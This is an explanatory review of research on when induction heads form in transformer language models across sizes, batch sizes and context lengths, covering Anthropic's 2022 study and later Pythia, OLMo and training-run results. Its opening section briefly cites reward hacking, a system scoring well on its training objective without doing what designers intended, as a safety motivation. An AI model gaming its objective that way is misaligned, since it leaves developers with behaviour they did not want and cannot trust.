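# The timing of the induction head phase change across model sizes

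## What induction heads are and how their formation is dated

Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue a pattern that has already appeared once in the text. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that induction heads form in the same early window of training in models of very different sizes, after a few billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Later results support the finding that the timing doesn't depend on model size, but they show that the number of tokens varies with the settings of the training run.

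Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, called this window a phase change, meaning a short stretch of training in which induction heads form and the model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They thought such abrupt changes mattered for safety because dangerous behaviour might also appear abruptly, such as reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted. They hoped that studying a sudden change with a known mechanism would yield lessons for future systems.

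### The circuit

The models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer holds a vector of numbers for each token of a text, and its layers add to these vectors in sequence. The model then uses the final vector at each position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at that position and at every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight its position receives, and the weights add up to one. The head then copies information from those positions, in proportion to the weights, into the vector at the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced the term "induction head" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They stress that the choice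 of position is separable from the content copied, because different parameters in the head control each.

Take the text "Mrs Dursley opened the door. Mrs", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. The obvious continuation is "Dursley". Two heads in different layers can produce it:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "Dursley" it adds the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
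2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the second "Mrs" from the identity of that token. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each position encodes the token before it. The key at "Dursley" matches.
3. The induction head attends to "Dursley" and copies its identity to the current position, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

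After A B … A, an induction head predicts B, whatever A and B are, even if the pair never appeared in training. This prediction can be wrong. When Olsson and colleagues ran their models on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became worse during the phase change at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier cases of "Mrs".

Two heads can also produce the same behaviour in a second way. In GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that the earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" back to the first and copies its position, which the later head then uses to attend one place further on.

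An ordinary one-layer model cannot produce that dependence. Its heads all run in parallel, so none can use another's output, and the key at "Dursley" carries no information about the "Mrs" before it. Elhage and colleagues showed that what such a model can learn amounts to a very large table of three-token associations. For example, if "Dursley" appeared earlier and the current token is "Mrs", the model can make "Dursley" more likely. This works for pairings stored in the weights, but not for arbitrary new ones.

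*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer with *h* heads, vectors of *m* numbers and *p* bits of precision can solve the task on an input of *n* tokens only if *hmp* grows at least in proportion to *n*. With two layers, *h* and *m* can stay constant while *p* grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In the proof, Alice holds a string of *k* bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice does not know which, so she must send at least *k* bits to be sure he gets it. If a small one-layer model could solve the induction task, Alice could instead send a summary of the model's attention sums, whose size is proportional to *hmp*, and Bob could work out his bit from that. So *hmp* cannot be much smaller than *k*.

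This is a limit on size. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that bounds of this type do not show that a given number of heads fails at every dimension and precision. The theorem also does not settle the matter for the models Anthropic trained. Their small models had 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers, and the product, 9,216, exceeds their context length of 8,192 tokens. The structural argument about keys is the better explanation, and training results are consistent with it. Anthropic's ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task while two-layer ones learned it.

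### Two scores

To follow the text-prediction gain and the heads themselves through training, researchers need a number for each. The number for the gain is based on the next-token loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one gives zero.

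Later tokens are usually easier to predict because more text precedes them. The in-context learning score measures how much easier:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_{k}$ is the average loss at the *k*th token, taken over many texts. (Olsson and colleagues subtract in the opposite order in their formal definition, which only flips the sign.) A score of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. They chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily" and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. A more serious limitation is that the score is a difference, so it can stay flat while the model improves at both positions.

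The prefix-matching score looks inside the model, at one head at a time. Researchers generate a sequence of random tokens, repeat it, and measure how much attention the head gives to the token an induction head ought to attend to. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it for a sequence *x* that appears twice:

$$\text{PS}(h,l) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=|x|+1}^{2|x|}\alpha^{(h,l)}\left(x_i,\;x_{i-(|x|-1)}\right)$$

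Here |*x*| is the length of the sequence and α is the attention weight of head *h* in layer *l* from the first token in the brackets to the second. With a sequence of 50 tokens, position 51 repeats position 1, so the score averages the attention from position 51 to position 2, 52 to 3, and so on. The score ranges from 0 to 1. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014 on this version of the test. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times.

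Using random tokens rules out other reasons a head might attend to the right token. In ordinary prose, for example, a head might attend to "Dursley" just because names often follow "Mrs". The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, but under the 2022 definition an induction head must also copy, meaning that its output raises the probability of the token it attends to. Accuracy at completing the repeated sequence can also lag behind the change in attention, because it improves only when the right token becomes the model's top prediction. Aoyama and colleagues found that this accuracy rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score.

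### Tokens and updates

Training consists of updates. For each one, the model processes a batch of text sequences and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights once. The batch size is the number of sequences, the context length is the number of tokens in each, and their product is the number of tokens per update. It follows that

$$\text{tokens} = \text{updates} \times \text{batch size} \times \text{context length}$$

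Two models can therefore train on the same amount of text but receive very different numbers of updates. The Pythia models, an openly released family, were trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, or about 2.1 million tokens, so their first billion tokens took about 480 updates. A run with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update needs about 61,000 updates to cover a billion tokens.

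The formation of induction heads can be dated by how many tokens a model has processed or by how many times its weights have been updated. If every model in a comparison uses the same number of tokens per update, models that form induction heads after the same number of tokens also form them after the same number of updates, so no result can favour one measure over the other. Anthropic's models were close to this situation, since they all processed roughly a million tokens per update for at least the first two billion tokens.

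Separating the claims requires varying the number of tokens per update. Suppose a second run doubles the batch size and changes nothing else. If formation depends on the token count, induction heads should form after half as many updates. If it depends on the update count, they should form after the same number of updates, and so after twice as many tokens. Aoyama and colleagues found a result roughly between the two. With larger batches and longer contexts, induction heads formed after fewer updates but more tokens.

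### Dating an abrupt rise

Either way, the researcher has a curve and needs a date. Aoyama and colleagues describe three ways to get from one to the other:

- **Threshold:** take the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) at which the score exceeds a chosen value.
- **Steepest slope:** take the point at which the score rises fastest.
- **First bend:** fit a line of three straight segments to the curve, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and take the joint between the first two segments.

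They use the first bend. Olsson and colleagues marked an interval instead of a point and chose it based on the slope of the in-context learning score.

The choice matters more than one might expect. Here is an invented curve, purely as an illustration, for the best prefix-matching score in a model with a checkpoint every half billion tokens:

| Tokens (billions) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
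| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score (invented) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Now suppose that only the checkpoints at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 billion tokens survive, as on a schedule that doubles the interval each time. The rules give these dates, in billions of tokens:

| Rule | All eight checkpoints | Four checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First checkpoint above 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
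| Steepest slope (midpoint of the interval) | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| First bend (least-squares fit) | about 1.2 | undetermined |

Even with all eight checkpoints, the threshold date is twice the first-bend date for the same model and data. Neither date is wrong, because they mark different points in the rise. The first bend marks the start, the steepest slope marks somewhere in the middle, and the threshold date depends on the level chosen. A threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.5 would have given 1.5 billion. The threshold date also depends on both when the rise begins and how fast it goes, so a model whose score climbs slowly will get a late date even if it started on time.

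Using fewer checkpoints moves the threshold date later and the slope date earlier, and leaves too few points to fit three segments. When checkpoints are saved at doubling intervals, the threshold rule can give a date up to twice the true crossing. Anthropic saved its small models every 50 updates but its larger ones only at doubling intervals. The earliest public checkpoint of OLMo, an open model family, comes after 4 billion tokens, which Aoyama and colleagues judged likely to be too late to see the change.

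Dates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same dating rule and checkpoint spacing. Comparisons within one study are safer, since a rule that dates the change late should do so for every model whose curve has a similar shape. But coarse checkpoints can still hide an almost twofold difference between models. If one model crosses the threshold at 2.1 billion tokens and another at 3.9 billion, a doubling schedule with checkpoints at 2 and 4 billion dates both to 4 billion.

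## The original evidence from 34 Anthropic models

The claim that timing doesn't depend on size comes from 34 transformers that Olsson and colleagues followed through training. Timing was secondary to their main claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They mention the common timing within the first of six arguments for that claim, which is that induction heads form just as the in-context learning score rises. As a result, they give windows for groups of models rather than a separate date for each model. Each model was also trained only once, so we can't tell how much its date would shift with different random starting weights.

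### The models

The small models and the full-scale models matter most for the comparison across sizes. Anthropic trained the small models for this study in two versions, one with only attention layers and one that also has MLP layers, which are standard in language models and transform the vector at each position separately. The full-scale models all have MLP layers, and the larger ones are wider as well as deeper.

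| | Small models | Full-scale models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 1 to 6 | 4 to 40 |
| Parameters | about 2 million to 42 million | 13 million to 13 billion |
| Training data | about 10 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
| Checkpoints per model | 200, one every 50 updates | 14 or 15, at doubling intervals |

(The parameter counts leave out the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. Those for the small models follow from their width and number of layers.)

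*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail on the family that the full-scale models belong to. Models in this family were trained on 90% natural language and 10% Python code, with no text repeated. The family also includes a 52-billion-parameter model, but the induction head study only covers models up to 13 billion parameters. The rest of the 34 are variants of the small models, with either different training text or a modified attention mechanism.

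### One change, two windows

In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score climbs from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short stretch of training and then stays there. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rise sharply in the same stretch. The training loss also shows a bump, a period when it falls more steeply than just before or afterwards. The one-layer models show none of these changes, and the loss curves of the deeper small models first separate from theirs at the bump.

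The final score is about the same for a two-layer model as for the 13-billion-parameter one. Since the score starts and ends at similar levels whatever the model's size, any given level marks roughly the same stage of the change in each model, which helps date the change.

Olsson and colleagues give two different windows for the phase change. They put it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the main text, but at approximately 1 to 3 billion for the small models in the model details. The two ranges overlap only between 2.5 and 3 billion, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Later papers have had to choose between them. Aoyama and colleagues, for example, cite 1 to 3 billion.

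The two windows aren't a clean comparison between small and large models, because the main text applies the later window to models in general, including small ones. Taken at face value, they might suggest that small models change earlier than large ones, which would contradict the claim, but some of the gap could also come from measurement, because the full-scale models have so few checkpoints in this part of training.

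The six-layer small model with MLP layers and the six-layer full-scale model have the same width, the same number of heads and about 42 million parameters each. They differ mainly in that the full-scale model trained on an improved version of the data and some of its heads can attend only to nearby tokens. If their phase changes happened at clearly different points in training, something other than size would have to be responsible. We can't make this comparison without the timing for each model.

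### What the checkpoints can resolve

The full-scale models' checkpoints near the window fall as follows:

| Updates | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens (billions) | 0.54 | 1.07 | 2.15 | 4.29 | 8.59 |

Only one of these checkpoints lies between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so the comparison across the full range of model sizes is accurate only to within about a factor of two.

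The last two columns of the table don't apply to the two largest models, which have 24 and 40 layers. Their training schedule raised the number of tokens per update after 2,048 updates, and Olsson and colleagues don't say by how much. If the number had doubled immediately, for instance, the next checkpoint would have come at 6.4 billion tokens.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the low time resolution weakens their evidence that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. It also weakens the comparison between model sizes in the same way.

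Even so, a factor of two is a fairly tight limit when model sizes differ by a factor of a thousand. If the score jumps between the same two checkpoints in every full-scale model, and any effect of size is steady, the date of the change could shift by at most about 26% for each tenfold increase in parameters. Three such shifts multiply to a factor of two. The limit is looser if the two largest models had a later checkpoint. A strong trend would have been obvious. If the date halved with every tenfold increase, the largest model would have changed about three checkpoints before the smallest.

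The small models give more precise evidence about timing, but over a narrower range of sizes. Their checkpoints are only about 50 million tokens apart, so differences of a few percent should be visible. The ones that go through the phase change range only from about 5 million to 42 million parameters.

### Tokens, updates or particular text

The models used the same number of tokens per update (about 1.05 million, or 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens), so a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is also roughly 2,400 to 4,800 updates. The two largest models' tokens per update rose just before that window, which could have helped show whether the timing depends on tokens or updates, but their checkpoints are too far apart to tell.

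A third possible explanation is the order of the training data. All the models trained on a given dataset received the same examples in the same order, so they may have changed together because training reached some especially useful passage at the same point for each of them.

Because the models shared the same batch size, context length and data, these factors can't explain differences between model sizes. But the experiment also can't show how they affect when the change happens. It supports the claim that models of different sizes change at about the same time when trained this way, but not a general rule that models change after a few billion tokens.

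Olsson and colleagues tested the role of the text by training another set of small models only on internet books. The phase change developed in the same way, so no particular passage in the original mixture can be necessary, though they tested this only on small models.

Later work also makes a single trigger unlikely. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much individual training examples contributed to induction heads in small Pythia models, then retrained the models with altered data. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Removing or duplicating random examples had little effect. The influential examples were often highly repetitive, such as XML or LaTeX code, and were spread evenly through the training data. Induction scores still rose noticeably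 when the model learned from only a random 5% of the examples.

Induction heads don't depend on one particular passage to form, but the mix of training text can change when they form. The timing might have varied more across Anthropic's models if each had trained on a different mix.

### Warm-up and weight decay

Another possible common cause is the training schedule, which changes some settings at fixed points. Olsson and colleagues write that the window doesn't appear to correspond to any scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay (a setting that keeps shrinking the model's weights slightly). The details they give for the small models complicate this:

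- The learning rate warmed up over the first 1.5 billion tokens. This overlaps with the first quarter of the 1-to-3-billion window, as they acknowledge.
- Weight decay dropped at update 4,750, or about 5 billion tokens. They describe this as well past the phase change, which is true of the 1-to-3-billion window. But it coincides with the end of the 2.5-to-5-billion window.

Whichever window one uses, a scheduled change touches it.

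Even so, neither change looks like the trigger. The drop in weight decay comes too late to start the phase change in either window. The one-layer models had the same warm-up schedule but never went through a phase change.

Warm-up could still affect when the change happens without triggering it. The learning rate scales each update to the weights, so updates during warm-up are smaller. If the rate rose linearly, the first 1.5 billion tokens contributed the same total learning rate as 0.75 billion tokens at the full rate. This might have delayed induction heads by a similar amount in all the small models, making them form at a similar but later token count. Testing this would require runs with different warm-up lengths, which the study doesn't include.

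### Smeared keys

The one experiment that deliberately moved the date changed the attention mechanism. Instead of leaving it to a previous-token head to supply the keys with information about the preceding token, Olsson and colleagues built that information in directly, in what they call a "smeared key" architecture:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position *j*, and $\tilde{k}_j$ is the key that the head uses instead. Each head learns its own number α during training, and the function σ maps α to a value between 0 and 1. The head behaves normally when σ(α) is close to 1, but when it is close to 0, the key at each position is almost entirely the key of the preceding token. In the text "Mrs Dursley opened the door. Mrs", the key at "Dursley" then describes "Mrs", so the head can attend from the second "Mrs" to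 "Dursley" without help from another layer.

With this change, one-layer models went through the phase change, which they otherwise never do. Two-layer models went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models with the same training. (The main text extends this to larger models, but the results presented cover only one and two layers.)

The smeared-key models had the same data, tokens per update and warm-up as their ordinary counterparts, so the timing of the phase change also depends on architecture. A natural explanation is that much of the wait in an ordinary model is the time two layers take to start working together, which smeared keys make unnecessary. This would also explain why model size has little effect on the timing, if a larger model still has to coordinate the same two steps.

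A later experiment with a similar mechanism fits this explanation. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, let each head mix in the preceding token's key and also its value, the vector that carries the content a head copies. They trained models on artificial sequences in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before. A one-layer model with the new mechanism learned the task much faster than an ordinary two-layer model, while an ordinary four-layer model learned no faster than the two-layer one. Because this toy task measures correct predictions instead of the formation of heads, it is weak evidence about when induction heads form in real language models.

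### Learning speed on either side of the window

Size affects how quickly these models learn, even if it doesn't noticeably move the window. Olsson and colleagues plotted how fast the loss of models of different sizes fell with respect to the logarithm of the number of tokens. The order of the sizes reversed at the phase change, so the models that had been improving faster became the slower ones.

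"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is inconsistent about whether small or large models improve faster before the phase change window. It states that small models improve more slowly, then in the next sentence calls it unsurprising that they learn more quickly early in training. In either case, losses fell at different rates across model sizes both before and after the window, so the shared timing is not simply a result of all sizes learning at the same pace.

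## Checks on openly released models

Researchers outside Anthropic can check the claim only on models with public checkpoints from the first few billion tokens of training. The best candidates are the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI built to study how language models change with training and with size. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same text in the same order, with 2,097,152 tokens per update. The developers saved each model 154 times: before training, at every doubling from update 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 updates.

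Most other open model families have too few public checkpoints for testing the claim. Biderman and colleagues compared several families by the model with the fewest public checkpoints, which had one in GPT-2 and T5, two in OPT, eight in BLOOM and 30 in GPT-Neo.

Some newer model families have many public checkpoints, but these start late. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports that the first checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for the related model OLMoE. (Aoyama and colleagues give a figure of 4 billion for OLMo, which doesn't match the version Xu used.) If a model already has induction heads at its first public checkpoint, we can tell only that they formed before then.

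### Dates for Pythia

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reported an early replication. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) and *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) also followed induction heads through Pythia's training.

| Study | Pythia sizes | Checkpoints per model | Measure | When induction heads form |
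| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tigges and colleagues | 70 million to 2.8 billion | 154 | Induction behaviour, summed over the heads that matter for a task | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 8 | Average prefix-matching score of the top 2% of heads | Around update 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) in all seven models |
| Li | 160 million and 410 million | 22 | Prefix-matching and previous-token scores | Between 1 and 4 billion tokens |

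The measures differ enough for their agreement to count as evidence. Tigges and colleagues started from tasks, such as completing a sentence with a plausible end year for a war that began in 1732. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections in the model that could still do most of the task, then scored only the heads in that set. This approach could miss early induction heads because the search reveals little until the model can do the task. The resulting delay in detecting them seems small, since the models learned the war task immediately after their induction heads appeared.

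Yin and Steinhardt computed a prefix-matching score for every head, regardless of its role in a task. The top 2% of heads is a single head in the 70-million-parameter model but about 20 heads in the 6.9-billion-parameter one, so the larger model needs many more induction heads to reach the same average score. This could have made its phase change appear later, but the dates were the same.

Tigges and colleagues found that the largest models were slower than mid-sized ones to learn to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned this fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned at about the pace of the 160-million one. Tigges and colleagues didn't look for induction heads in the two largest models because of the compute required. Yin and Steinhardt's date for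 the 6.9-billion model suggests that late induction heads don't explain the slower learning, at least at that size. None of the three studies dates induction heads in the 12-billion model.

Yin and Steinhardt also dated a second type of head, the function-vector head, which forms after the early window. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of a task that the model has inferred from examples in its prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. They appeared around update 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and kept getting stronger until the end of training.

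Given this result, the 2022 claim can hold only for some senses of "in-context learning". Many researchers use the term for the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that accuracy on such tasks began to rise when induction heads appeared but kept rising throughout training. When they disabled induction heads in fully trained models with more than a billion parameters, but left the top function-vector heads intact, accuracy fell no more than when they disabled random heads. Models don't gain most of their ability to learn from examples in the early window, even though they may gain most of their in-context learning score then.

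### How closely the sizes agree

Pythia's 154 checkpoints sound like plenty, but very few of them fall in the part of training that matters here:

| Updates | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens (billions) | 0.54 | 1.07 | 2.10 | 4.19 | 6.29 |

Pythia has only one checkpoint between updates 512 and 2,000. Up to update 2,000, its checkpoints are spaced almost the same as those of Anthropic's full-scale models, so they don't give a more precise time for the phase change. "Soon after 2 billion tokens" and "around update 1,000" probably both describe the one checkpoint between updates 512 and 2,000.

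Even if all seven of Yin and Steinhardt's models lack induction heads at update 512 and have them at update 1,000, the times at which the heads form could differ by almost a factor of two. The models range from 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, so a steady effect of size could shift that time by up to about 30% for each tenfold increase in parameters. This is close to the 26% limit for Anthropic's models. The real limit for Yin and Steinhardt's models may be looser, because with eight checkpoints per model, some of the gaps between checkpoints are large.

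Li's results allow a closer comparison between two sizes because both models were partway through the change at one checkpoint. In both, the previous-token head's attention to the preceding token was about 0.01 up to half a billion tokens, 0.37 at update 512 and 0.95 at update 1,000. Because this attention rose so quickly, a model well ahead of the other should have had a clearly higher value at update 512. The matching values are good evidence that the first half of the circuit formed at nearly the same time in both models, but the larger has only 3.6 times as many non-embedding parameters. Li reports that induction behaviour followed within the same window, but doesn't give a similar halfway value for it.

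The Pythia models also differ in learning rate, though they share their data, tokens per update and warm-up length. The peak rate falls by a factor of about eight, from 0.001 in the 70-million model to 0.00012 in the 6.9-billion one. If larger models tend to form induction heads sooner, and lower learning rates delay them, the two effects could cancel out. The 410-million and 1-billion models avoid this problem because they have the same peak rate, and Yin and Steinhardt date the induction heads in both to around update 1,000. But these two models differ in size by less than a factor of three, so this is only a small check.

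We also know little about how much chance affects when induction heads form. Biderman and colleagues didn't repeat their runs with different random seeds because they estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. They trained each model size twice, once on the Pile (a public collection of English text) and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Yin and Steinhardt used the second set of models, while Li appears to have used the first. Their dates are compatible for the two sizes they both studied, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the exact text or on chance in a single run.

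Li did vary the random seed in a much smaller experiment, with two-layer models trained on artificial sequences that can only be predicted by induction. Five models with rotary position encoding, the method Pythia uses to represent token order, formed the circuit after 940 updates on average, with a spread of about 55. Five otherwise similar models with a learned vector for each position all formed it at update 600. In this setting, changing the position encoding affected the timing much more than changing the seed did. We can't infer from toy models how large either effect would be in Pythia, but the result is a reason to be careful when comparing timing across model families.

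Finally, Pythia is no better than Anthropic's models for separating the effect of tokens from that of updates, because Biderman and colleagues retrained the whole family with a uniform batch size. In an earlier release, which is still available, the 160-million, 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models used about 4 million tokens per update and the others used 2 million. However, those models offer little information about the start of the change, because checkpoints from the first 512 updates were added only with the retraining.

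### Later dates for OLMo and OLMoE

Xu's dates for the induction circuit look like evidence against a common window. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters that uses only about 1 billion of them for any one token. Xu measured each head's selectivity, which is how many times more attention it gives to the token an induction head should attend to than to an average other token. Xu dates the circuit to the first sampled checkpoint at which at least three heads have a selectivity of 50 or more.

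| Model | Xu's date (billions of tokens) | Previous checkpoint sampled | Signs of earlier formation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | about 6 | 1.1 | A head with selectivity 125 at 2.1 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 | 10 | Two of the three final heads by 10 billion, and possibly one by 2 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 | none | At least five heads already present at the first public checkpoint |

All three models use about a billion parameters per token, so these dates would show little about the effect of model size even if they were exact. Exact dates would be evidence against the idea that induction heads form after a fixed number of tokens in any model, but none of the three is reliable enough to show that.

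For Pythia, the late date comes mostly from the choice of checkpoints. Xu skipped the two public checkpoints between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but used one of them, at update 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), in a separate test of how much selectivity arises by chance. The strongest head there had a selectivity of 125, far above the chance level of about 1.5 (the 99th percentile when Xu picked the target token at random). This matches the dates from the other Pythia studies. Xu doesn't report how many heads were above 50 at that checkpoint, so the three-head rule might still give a later date.

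The rule is a large part of the problem for OLMo. The model has only three heads above the threshold even at the end of training, so it can't meet a three-head requirement until it reaches its final count. Pythia 1B has at least five at 6 billion tokens, so it meets the requirement more easily. Requiring only one or two heads would give OLMo an earlier date.

How much earlier is unclear, because Xu's results are inconsistent. In one table, one of OLMo's three final heads first appears at 2 billion tokens and the other two at 10 billion. But in discussing how the circuit changes over time, Xu reports that induction first appears in OLMo at about 10 billion.

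OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B both use about 2.1 million tokens per update, so the 2-billion-token checkpoint is update 1,000 in both. If OLMo has no induction heads at that point, it develops them later than Pythia, and something other than size or tokens per update must explain the delay. The training data and the learning rate are obvious candidates. If OLMo already has an induction head, the two models may have changed at about the same time. Running the prefix-matching test on every head at that public checkpoint could settle this.

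OLMoE's public checkpoints give only an upper limit on when its induction heads formed. The first, taken after 5,000 updates, already has them, so they could have formed at 2 billion tokens or at 15 billion.

### Heads that change after they form

Individual induction heads don't always last, even though the model can still do induction. In Xu's three models, only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads were in both. The selectivity of the two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from above 150 to 3 or less. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in Pythia had started out as induction heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) saw a similar change in OLMo-2-7B, where some heads that first copied single tokens later copied whole words. The pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

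Because of this turnover, a researcher who picks out the strongest induction heads at the end of training and traces them backwards may miss the heads that formed first and date the phase change too late. Scoring every head at each checkpoint is safer.

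## Training runs that vary batch size and context length

Anthropic's models processed about one million tokens per update and the Pythia models about two million, a range too narrow to show how batch size affects the phase change. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) trained models on much smaller batches. They were studying why language models match human reading times best early in training and less well later. Earlier work had put the turning point at about 2 billion tokens, but Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that it depended on the phase change instead.

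The two-layer models, built like GPT-2, formed induction heads after about 64 million tokens, roughly 30 times fewer than the 2 billion Pythia needed. But they took about 15,600 updates, roughly 16 times as many as Pythia's 1,000, because with a batch size of 4 and a context length of 1,024 they processed only 4,096 tokens per update.

This comparison doesn't isolate batch size, because the two groups of models also differ in size and training text. But Aoyama and Wilcox also trained small models with several batch sizes, and the phase change came at different points in training. They concluded that its timing depends on the number of updates as well as the number of tokens.

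### A formula for the date

Aoyama and colleagues then measured the effects of batch size and context length. Most of their runs used a two-layer model with 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 at a context length of 1,024, and the context length from 4 to 2,048 at a batch size of 16. They also trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters at seven settings each, and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. After excluding three models that never formed induction heads, they had 35 emergence points. They dated each one by the first bend in the prefix-matching curve.

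They assumed that the number of updates *U* is a constant times a power of the batch size *B* and a power of the context length *C*. Taking logarithms turns this into a linear equation, which they fitted by least squares:

$$\ln U = 13.26 - 0.37\ln B - 0.62\ln C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. Multiplying by *B* × *C*, the tokens per update, gives the number of tokens *N*:

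$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Each formula includes both *B* and *C*, so the update count and the token count vary with batch size and context length. Doubling the batch size reduces updates by 23% but increases tokens by 55%, and doubling the context length reduces updates by 35% but increases tokens by 30%.

Aoyama and colleagues also ran six settings with three random seeds each. Their table of results gives no units, but the entries appear to be base-10 logarithms of the number of updates. Converted on that basis, the averages compare with the formula as follows:

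| Batch size | Context length | Updates, formula | Updates, seed average | Tokens, formula (millions) | Tokens, seed average (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 16 | 21 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 27 | 28 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 | 53 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 60 | 94 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 | 127 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 407 | 426 |

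At a context length of 1,024, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 cuts the number of updates before the phase change to about a quarter but multiplies the number of tokens by eight or nine. The random seed has a much smaller effect, with a standard deviation between seeds of 2% to 16%, depending on the setting.

The formula's errors follow a pattern, however. In the seed runs, going from a batch size of 16 to 128 cut the updates by 70%, but going from 128 to 512 cut them by only 16%, where the formula gives 40%. Doubling the context length from 1,024 to 2,048 cut them by 11%, where the formula gives 35%. The benefit of more tokens per update seems to level off, which a formula with fixed exponents can't capture. (The dates for large batches are rougher, because checkpoints after the first 100 million tokens are 100 million apart.)

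Aoyama and colleagues also note that the timing of the phase change, measured in updates, varies little beyond a batch size of 128. They suggest that a larger batch makes each update less noisy, but only up to a point. Beyond it, induction heads would form after a roughly fixed number of updates, so the number of tokens needed would grow in proportion to the batch size.

For Pythia's settings, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Most other studies date Pythia's induction heads to about 2 billion tokens, but they use the point where a score is already high, which should come after the first bend that the formula predicts. In Li's measurements, attention to the previous token started to rise between 0.5 and 1.1 billion tokens, which is consistent with the formula. But this isn't an independent test, since the formula is based partly on the Pythia models.

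The paper's reported correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include the tokens per update, which vary about 4,000-fold across the models. Even a rule that every model needs the same number of updates would produce a high correlation. A better test is to fit the formula on 28 models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. Across five such splits, R² ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 (1 is a perfect prediction), which is still good for a formula with three constants.

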